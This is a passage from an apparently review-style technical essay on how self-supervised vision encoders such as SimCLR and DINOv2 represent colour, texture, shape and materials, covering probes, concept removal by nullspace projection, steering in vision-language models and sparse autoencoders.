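*The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (Zhuang, 2023) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that contrastive features depend more on colour than features learned with labels do. Zhuang trained MoCo v2, SimCLR, SimSiam and a supervised network of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. The three self-supervised networks made the same mistake on 384 test images, and the supervised network classified 265 of these correctly. One of the 265 shows a brown aeroplane that all three self-supervised networks classified as a horse.

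For each of these images, Zhuang found the four images with the most similar features and measured how much their hues differed. The average difference was 27.0 to 28.9 for the three self-supervised networks and 33.2 for the supervised one, so the self-supervised networks' matches were closer in colour.

This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that stronger jitter removes colour from one method's features. Zhuang left the jitter unchanged and compared self-supervised training with training on labels. Training on labels may discard even more colour, because separating red cars from blue ones doesn't help a network label both as "car". Features that contain little colour can also still group some images by colour when there is no better cue.

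The choice of images also favours Zhuang's conclusion, because the self-supervised networks failed on all 265 and the supervised one succeeded. If misleading colours caused many of these failures, the neighbours would have similar colours even if the networks rarely relied on colour elsewhere. On the whole test set, converting the pictures to greyscale lowered the self-supervised networks' scores by 3.4 to 4.4 points and the supervised network's by 5.4, which suggests that the supervised one relied on colour slightly more.

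Zhuang also reports that the supervised network recognises black silhouettes better than the self-supervised networks do, with 60.9% accuracy compared with 46.7% to 56.7%. But it also recognises ordinary pictures better, with 95.2% compared with about 88%. Dividing each network's silhouette accuracy by its ordinary accuracy gives 0.64 for the supervised network and SimSiam, 0.63 for MoCo and 0.53 for SimCLR, so by this measure only SimCLR seems clearly worse at using outlines.

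### Cropping, blur and texture

Random cropping should favour texture over shape. A crop of a zebra may cut off its head and legs but will usually still show stripes. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50 networks with ImageNet labels under different augmentations, then measuring each network's shape bias on the standard cue-conflict images.

| Training images | Shape bias | Named by shape | Named by texture | ImageNet accuracy |
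|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Centre crops | 28.4% | 16.3% | 41.1% | 70.7% |
| Random crops, colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Random crops, blur | 25.2% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| Random crops, noise | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Larger crops, all three distortions, longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Cropping increases texture bias, as expected, while colour distortion, blur and noise each reduce it. With the strongest combination, the network classifies by shape most of the time, but ImageNet accuracy falls by 5.5 points. Blur and noise probably reduce texture bias because they damage fine patterns more than outlines. The effect of colour distortion is harder to interpret because cue-conflict images also copy the texture picture's colours, so a network that learns to ignore colour may give fewer "texture"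 answers for that reason alone.

These networks learned from labels, but self-supervised methods use the same kinds of augmentation. Shape bias also doesn't show how well a probe could decode texture.

Zini and colleagues provide more direct evidence about decodability by running linear probes on T1K+, a collection of close-up photographs of textures. With encoders trained on small ImageNet pictures, accuracy was 35.8% without colour augmentation, 26.0% with default jitter and 32.5% with Planckian jitter. After training on full-size ImageNet pictures, it was 71.4% with default jitter and 77.4% with Planckian jitter. Default jitter therefore seems to harm texture recognition, although they expected it to strengthen texture features. However, the probes may be using colour, since many of the textures have characteristic colours. Greyscale versions of T1K+ would help to separate the effects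 of colour and texture.

None of these experiments used material labels, so one can only guess at the effects on materials from their visual cues. Jitter would make the brown of wood less useful, blur would hide its grain, and cropping would leave both intact wherever the wood fills enough of the picture.

### Matching views or filling in patches

The training task can matter as well as the augmentation. Hermann and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on several tasks without labels and measured their shape bias. A network trained to detect how far a picture was rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a supervised network. The difference comes almost entirely from the rotation network recognising far fewer textures (29.8% compared with 48.2%), since it recognised hardly more shapes (14.2% compared with 13.5%).

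SimCLR and an older method, Exemplar, both learn by matching views of the same image, but SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0% and Exemplar had 14.4%. Knowing that an encoder was trained this way is therefore not enough to predict how it treats texture.

*Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) reports a related effect of the loss when features from already trained DINO and SwAV models are trained further to be invariant to crops or geometric distortions. SimCLR's loss consistently corrupted the original feature space, while another loss, MaWa, achieved strong invariance and preserved more of the structure. The paper did not test colour changes, but the result suggests that features can become invariant to one change without losing everything else.

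The evidence on whether masked reconstruction preserves colour is mixed. MAE's clusters follow colour far more than DINOv2's do, but in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, probes on colour pictures do about equally well with both models. Colour seems to account for more of the variation in MAE's features without being easier to read from them. The two models also differ in training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training task.

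Moutakanni and colleagues trained DINOv2 on the 14 million images of ImageNet-22k with crops and masking but without colour changes. It reached 84.0% on ImageNet and 75.1% on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plant and animal species. I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden regions, reached 71.3% and 55.3% when also trained on ImageNet-22k. DINOv2's advantage on objects and species therefore does not depend on colour jitter, though the two runs also differ in network size and other settings.

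They also removed DINOv2's masked-patch task but kept its view matching. With the usual augmentation, this lowered the score for outlining objects and surfaces from 45.6 to 41.4, raised species accuracy from 73.6% to 74.7% and hardly changed ImageNet accuracy. Predicting hidden patches thus seems to help most when a task needs separate information about each part of the picture. No one has yet tested whether it also makes materials easier to decode from the patch tokens.

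### DINOv2 and DINOv3

The small networks were ResNets trained on at most 1.3 million images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are transformers trained on far more data, but *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) describes similar augmentation for both: random crops, flips, colour jitter, blur and solarisation (inverting bright pixels). Colour probes do well on DINOv2, especially on its larger versions, and much worse when the pictures are grey. Some visible colour clearly survives the jitter, so jitter did not remove colour as thoroughly as in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

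Moutakanni and colleagues' main experiment comes closest to a controlled test at this scale. Jitter makes matching views differ in colour and also gives the network more varied images to learn from. Ordinary experiments cannot separate these two effects. To do so, the researchers added a condition in which all views of an image receive the same colour changes. The network still trains on distorted colours, but the loss no longer penalises features that track them. The table compares four kinds of training for a large DINOv2 transformer. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the features of 16 altered views of an image, where 1 means they all point in the same direction.

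| Training views | ImageNet (142 million training images) | Species (142 million) | Traffic signs (14 million) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate colour changes for each view | 84.4% | 73.6% | 80.3% | 0.69 |
| Same colour changes for all views | 84.0% | 73.6% | 78.9% | 0.64 |
| Crops of varying size, no colour changes | 83.5% | 71.1% | 76.3% | 0.58 |
| Crops at a fixed scale, no colour changes | 83.4% | 71.4% | 85.1% | 0.56 |

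Giving all views the same colour changes makes the features less invariant, as expected, but does not improve species recognition. On ImageNet, the gap between the first two conditions shrinks from 1.3 points with about a million training images to 0.4 with 142 million. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by adding variety to the training data, and only secondarily by forcing views to agree.

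Removing the jitter lowers accuracy on traffic signs by 4 points, even though the signs have distinctive colours. Accuracy then rises by almost 9 points when the crops also stop varying in scale, so the improvement comes from the change in scale rather than colour.

These results do not show that jitter leaves colour information intact in large encoders, because a network can recognise species or signs by fine detail without using their colours, as with Flowers-102. The similarity score cannot show this either, because it covers crops and blur as well as colour. Training probes for colours, textures and materials on Moutakanni and colleagues' four encoders would be a much better test, and it would take little compute compared with the roughly 150,000 GPU-hours their study used.

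More recent work has not settled the matter. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) compares networks trained with different types and strengths of augmentation, including random greyscale, by measuring distances between their whole feature spaces. These distances can show how much training changed the features, but not whether it affected colour or texture. Comparing the published model sizes of DINOv2 or DINOv3 does not help either, because only the largest model in each family was trained from scratch. The smaller ones were trained to reproduce a larger model's features, so their colour information may come from that model.

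## Removing concepts from the features and finding concepts without labels

A successful colour probe on DINOv2 shows that colour can be decoded from the features, but not that a classifier built on them uses colour to recognise objects. Researchers test whether it does by removing colour from the features and measuring how much worse the classifier becomes. Probes can find only concepts that someone has labelled, whereas sparse autoencoders search the features for recurring patterns without labels. People then try to name the patterns.

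### Projecting out a concept

Suppose an encoder has two features. Images without fur average 0 on both, while images with fur average 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Within each group, the features vary independently and are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. If the groups are equally common, the best linear probe for fur has the weights w = (3, 4) and is right for 96% of images. To remove what this probe detects, one multiplies every feature vector by

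$$P = I - \frac{ww^\top}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

This subtracts the part of each vector that lies along w. The average furry image moves from (3, 1) to (1.44, −1.08), where the weighted sum is 3 × 1.44 − 4 × 1.08 = 0. The weighted sum becomes 0 for every other image too, so the old probe can no longer separate them.

A new probe trained on the projected features is still right about fur 85% of the time, because furry images average 1.8 units away from the others along the one direction that remains. Researchers therefore keep training new probes and projecting out their directions until a new probe does no better than chance, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. They then compare accuracy on the target task, such as classifying ImageNet pictures, before and after the removal.

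In this example, the second projection reduces every image to (0, 0), so all other concepts disappear along with fur. An encoder with 2,048 features loses much less with each projection, but a concept spread over many directions may take many projections to remove.

### Why removing "fur" can also remove "dog"

A fur probe can succeed by recognising dogs, cats and bears, just as a "yellow" probe can by recognising bananas. The fur probe's weights then distinguish kinds of animal, so projecting them out of the features removes information about the animals. ImageNet accuracy would fall even if the classifier had never used the look of fur.

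In a dataset of only dogs and cars, "fur" and "dog" have identical labels, so removing every linear trace of one also removes the other. If the dataset also has cats, the difference between dogs and cats can survive, because both have fur. But the removal damages any concept whose direction partly overlaps with the fur direction. Suppose dogs differ from other animals by one unit along some direction, and the features vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. A dog probe is then right 84% of the time. If the dog direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the fur direction, only √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 units remain after the fur direction is projected out, and accuracy falls to 73%.

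### Removing visual words from four encoders

Oleszkiewicz, Basaj and colleagues (2022), in *Which Visual Features Impact the Performance of Target Task in Self-supervised Learning?*, applied this method to MoCo v1, SimCLR v2, BYOL and SwAV, the four self-supervised methods Basaj and colleagues had compared a year earlier. The concepts were again visual words, this time 50 groups of similar image fragments.

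The researchers asked 97 volunteers to rate how important brightness, colour, texture, lines, two-dimensional shape and three-dimensional form were to each word, on a scale from 1 to 7. Volunteers saw 12 random fragments for each word. For each of the six qualities, the researchers removed the five words with the highest ratings and trained a new ImageNet classifier on the rest. The table shows by how many percentage points this reduced top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the classifier's five best guesses.

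| Encoder | Accuracy before removal | Brightness | Colour | Texture | Lines | Shape | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 82.5% | 3.09 | 4.27 | 3.84 | 4.04 | 2.98 | 4.73 |
| SimCLR v2 | 86.0% | 2.00 | 2.44 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| BYOL | 86.5% | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.35 | 2.75 | 2.36 | 3.49 |
| SwAV | 92.4% | 2.20 | 2.94 | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 2.09 |
| Average | 86.9% | 2.82 | 3.26 | 2.34 | 2.58 | 2.21 | 3.21 |

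Oleszkiewicz and colleagues emphasise that removing three-dimensional forms does much more damage than removing textures, with average drops of 3.2 and 2.3 points. But removing colour does as much damage as removing form, and removing two-dimensional shape does slightly less than removing texture. They also write that all the encoders except MoCo v1 are least sensitive to texture, which is clearly true only of SimCLR v2. SwAV drops less when the shape words are removed, and BYOL drops by practically the same amount for shape and texture. So the results do not show that classification depends more on high-level qualities than on low-level ones.

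The order also changes with the number of words removed. When the researchers removed only one or two, losing brightness or colour words did the most damage in every encoder except MoCo v1. Form words became more important as more words were removed, perhaps because they are more varied and overlap less.

A larger problem is that the study has no control for removing arbitrary directions. Some words may take many more projections to remove than others, and deleting more directions tends to lower accuracy whatever they represent. A suitable control would delete the same number of random directions, or directions from probes trained on random labels. Without one, a one-point difference between texture and form is hard to interpret.

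The groups also differ from those that attribute probes usually test, and none of them corresponds to materials. Volunteers rated a word made up of grass fragments highly for both colour and texture, and removing it deletes information about grass rather than about the colour green.

Retraining can also keep the losses small, because a classifier that had relied on fur to recognise wolves could learn to use their ears instead. The losses therefore measure only the information that the remaining features cannot replace, which may be less than the original classifier used.

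The study's comparison with ordinary probes is more useful. Across the visual words, the correlation between how well a probe detects a word and how much performance drops when the word is removed ranges from 0.14 for SimCLR v2 to 0.52 for MoCo v1 among the four encoders. Probe accuracy accounts for only 2% to 27% of the variation in the drops. In SimCLR v2, for example, words associated with lines and with forms are about equally decodable, but removing the form words lowers performance by 2.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the line words. Noise in such small drops would also weaken the correlation, but the result agrees with the evidence from cue-conflict images that an attribute can be easy to decode without determining the output.

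### Steering colours and materials in vision-language models

Another way to test whether a model uses a concept is to change the concept in its features and see whether its answer changes. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) did this with vision-language models, in which an image encoder passes its patch vectors to a language model that answers questions about the picture.

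Their method uses the language model itself to find the direction for each attribute. Given a question such as which word best describes an object's colour, the language model computes an output vector and compares it with a vector u_t for every possible answer t. Write v for the average of the object's patch vectors and v₀ for the average of v over many images. The researchers calculate how the output vector changes when v changes slightly, which gives a matrix of derivatives, and average this matrix over a few images to obtain J. The score of answer t is then approximately

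$$z_t = u_t^\top J\,(v - v_0)$$

This is a linear probe whose weights for "yellow" are Jᵀu_yellow. To steer the model from yellow to pink, the researchers add a multiple of Jᵀ(u_pink − u_yellow) to every patch vector of the object. In one example, steering changed the model's prediction of a boat's material from rubber to wood.

For the main test, they used Visual Attributes in the Wild and the model Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained an ordinary linear probe on 16 images of each of the four most common colours, materials, shapes and object names. The first three rows of the table show how often each method chose the correct option out of four. The last two rows show how often steering made the model give the intended answer, with every change equal in length to v. The steering probe had 256 training images per option.

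| | Colour | Material | Shape | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe | 55.0% | 63.6% | 51.9% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy, linear approximation of the language model | 72.5% | 78.9% | 65.5% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy, full model | 90.0% | 89.5% | 74.2% | 82.3% |
| Steering success, linear probe | 57.0% | 50.7% | 42.8% | 5.0% |
| Steering success, linear approximation | 83.5% | 82.2% | 86.3% | 43.8% |

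With the same image features, the linear probe is 32 points better at object names than at colours, but the full model is 8 points better at colours than at names. De Senneville and colleagues explain that a probe with few labelled examples relies on the most prominent information in the features, which is the object's identity. The same reversal occurs in the four other models they tested. Part of the reversal may come from the labels, because an object can have several correct names and only the probe learns which one the dataset uses. Still, the result is a strong reason not to conclude from a small training set that an encoder represents objects better than colours.

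Some colours remain hard for linear probes. With 16 positive and 16 negative examples, no linear method exceeded 67% accuracy on "pale blue" or "bright blue", while the full model reached about 94%. The language model can combine the patch vectors nonlinearly, whereas the probes receive only their average.

The steering results also show that directions that separate images well may have little effect on the model's answers. The linear probe predicts object names with 86.8% accuracy, yet moving the features along its directions rarely changes the name the model gives. Even with the better method, names are harder to change than attributes. The researchers suggest that identity takes up a large part of the features, so a change of the same length may not be enough.

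Steering has side effects, as removing the concept of fur does. The researchers adjusted the strength of each method until it succeeded 40% of the time. At that strength, steering an object's colour, material, shape or activity also changed the object's name in 10.9% of cases with the linear probe's directions and 8.7% with the language model's. The probe's direction for "wooden" may therefore include some information about chairs.

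The other four models were Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, Idefics3-8B and Ministral 3 8B. De Senneville and colleagues do not name the five models' image encoders, though they say that such models usually feed CLIP features to a language model. They tested no self-supervised encoder on its own. DINOv2 has no language model to answer questions, so the method cannot be applied to it directly, and the steering results may not carry over. The effect of a small training set on linear probes probably carries over, at least to encoders whose features mostly reflect object identity. Training colour and object probes on DINOv2 with 16, 256 and several thousand images per class would test this.

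### Sparse autoencoders

Removal and steering both start from a concept that a person has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for a set of directions from which it can rebuild every feature vector using only a few at a time. Write A for a table with one row of d features for each token. The autoencoder approximates it as

$$A \approx ZD$$

D is a dictionary of c directions, called atoms, and each row of Z gives the strength of every atom in one token. Training minimises the squared difference between A and ZD, with no negative strengths and at most k non-zero strengths in each row. A small network computes Z from A, so computing the strengths for a new image takes a single pass.

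The dictionary usually has many more atoms than there are features. Suppose there are two features and three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The token (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first atom plus 1.6 times the second, but it is also 2 times the third. With k = 1, only the second description is allowed. If many wooden surfaces have tokens along this direction, the third atom may come to represent wood without anyone providing the label.

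For *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), Fel, Wang and colleagues trained such a dictionary on the base version of DINOv2. It has 32,000 atoms for 768 features, with eight atoms active per token. Each of the 1.4 million ImageNet pictures supplied 261 tokens: 256 patch tokens, the CLS token and four registers, which are extra tokens that do not belong to any patch. The dictionary accounts for more than 88% of the variance in the features, but the rest could still contain decodable concepts.

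### What the DINOv2 atoms respond to

Fel and colleagues name atoms mainly by looking at the images and patches that activate them most. They also generate exaggerated versions of these images, and for some atoms they hide or distort parts of an image to see what changes the response. They do not match the atoms against a labelled dataset.

To find out which atoms a task uses, one can start from a linear classifier with weights W on the features. Since A ≈ ZD, its scores AWᵀ are approximately Z(DWᵀ), so DWᵀ gives the weight of each atom for each class. An atom's importance for a class is its weight times its average strength. For example, an atom with an average strength of 0.05 and a weight of 4 contributes 0.2 to the average score of a class. This measure can undervalue atoms that are rare but decisive, such as one that responds only to a zebra's stripes.

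Classifying ImageNet pictures uses a wide range of atoms, including ones for objects and their parts. For several classes, one of the three most important atoms is active everywhere except on the object. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" atoms. One is active on the grass around a rabbit but becomes inactive when the rabbit is hidden. Someone who looked only at where it is active would probably call it "background" or "grass".

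This also affects probes on image regions. A patch token from the floor can contain information about a chair elsewhere in the picture, so averaging the tokens over a region does not guarantee that a material probe relies only on the surface in that region.

Outlining objects uses a narrower set of atoms, and the 50 most important all respond to edges and contours. To study depth, the researchers distorted pictures in five ways, including blurring and warping, and recorded how the 100 most important atoms responded. They found three main groups of atoms, which respond to perspective lines, shadows and what their plain-language account calls texture gradients (changes in the fineness of visible detail). Many atoms respond to a mixture of these. Texture therefore seems to help with judging depth, but this is not evidence that DINOv2 has separate atoms for "striped" or "bubbly".

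Hundreds of atoms are active only on the registers. They seem to represent properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Only one atom is exclusive to the CLS token, and it is active in every image. Probes that use only the CLS token or the patch tokens may therefore miss some of what DINOv2 represents about lighting and style.

Fel and colleagues give individual examples of atoms that respond to materials, textures or colours, but do not count all such atoms. In one example, the atoms for white and black shirts point in nearly opposite directions. Matching every atom against Broden's labelled regions, as Network Dissection does for single units, would provide a count, but it would depend partly on the method. An atom's strength cannot be negative, so a single white–black axis needs two atoms, one for each end. The researchers also suggest that training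 may assign more atoms to directions with more variance. A group of concepts with few atoms could therefore be as decodable as one with many.

### Unstable dictionaries and subjective names

If repeating the training produces different atoms, the concepts may come from the autoencoder as much as from the encoder. An earlier paper with the same first author, *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), measured this problem. For two dictionaries of c atoms, each of length 1, it pairs the atoms so that they agree as well as possible and averages their cosine similarities:

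$$S = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here π pairs each atom dᵢ in one dictionary with an atom in the other. The score is 1 if the dictionaries are identical. For a standard sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, it was about 0.5 when only the random seed changed. The paper's rough interpretation is that half the concepts remain and half are new. The same average would result if every atom had a match with a similarity of 0.5, which would be worse because no atom would be fully reproducible. In one example, the second most important atom for "rabbit" had a best match of only 0.58 in another run.

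The proposed remedy requires every atom to be a weighted average of real feature vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. This constraint prevents training from placing atoms in parts of the feature space where no image lies. For the DINOv2 dictionary, Fel and colleagues approximate the real vectors by 128,000 cluster centres. An atom can still come close to "red" in general, because averaging many different red patches partly cancels their other contents. The *Archetypal SAE* paper reports that the constraint makes dictionaries about as stable as those from older methods. A relaxed version, which lets atoms move slightly away from the averages, also rebuilds the features as well as standard autoencoders.

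This answers the objection about instability well, but not the one about names. Two runs can agree on an atom while two people disagree about whether it represents fur, brown or "furry animal". De Senneville and colleagues also object that naming atoms takes extra machinery, and that steering with them works only to a limited extent. Asking several people to name the same atoms independently, then testing the names on new images, would show how subjective the names are. Fel and colleagues present their results as observations about one model, made with one dictionary on which they depend, and do not claim to have identified the concepts' causal role.

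### Does each concept have one direction?

Probes, projections and sparse autoencoders all treat a concept as a direction in the feature space. Fel and colleagues suggest this may be too simple and propose that each token is a sum of several mixtures. One mixture could place it near the landmark "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colours, and a third near "fluffy" among textures. A concept is then a region around a landmark, and a token moved far enough towards the landmark will pass it.

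They support this with a test in which weighted averages of about ten landmark vectors rebuilt an image's tokens more accurately than the sparse autoencoder did. The comparison favours the landmarks, though, because they are chosen anew for each image, while the autoencoder uses the same 32,000 atoms for every image. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and note that other arrangements could produce the same results.

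Colours show why the difference matters. De Senneville and colleagues generated pictures that changed gradually from yellow through orange to red, and found that the features of Qwen3-VL-4B moved along a nearly straight line between the directions for yellow and red. Suppose an encoder placed yellow at 0, orange at 0.5 and red at 1 on such a line and encoded nothing else about colour. A yes-or-no linear probe could separate yellow or red from the rest, but not orange, because no single threshold isolates the middle. A linear probe that picked the highest-scoring of the three colours could identify orange if, at position x on the line, it gave yellow a score of 0, orange x − 0.25 and red 2x − 1. Projecting out the line to remove orange would also remove yellow and red.
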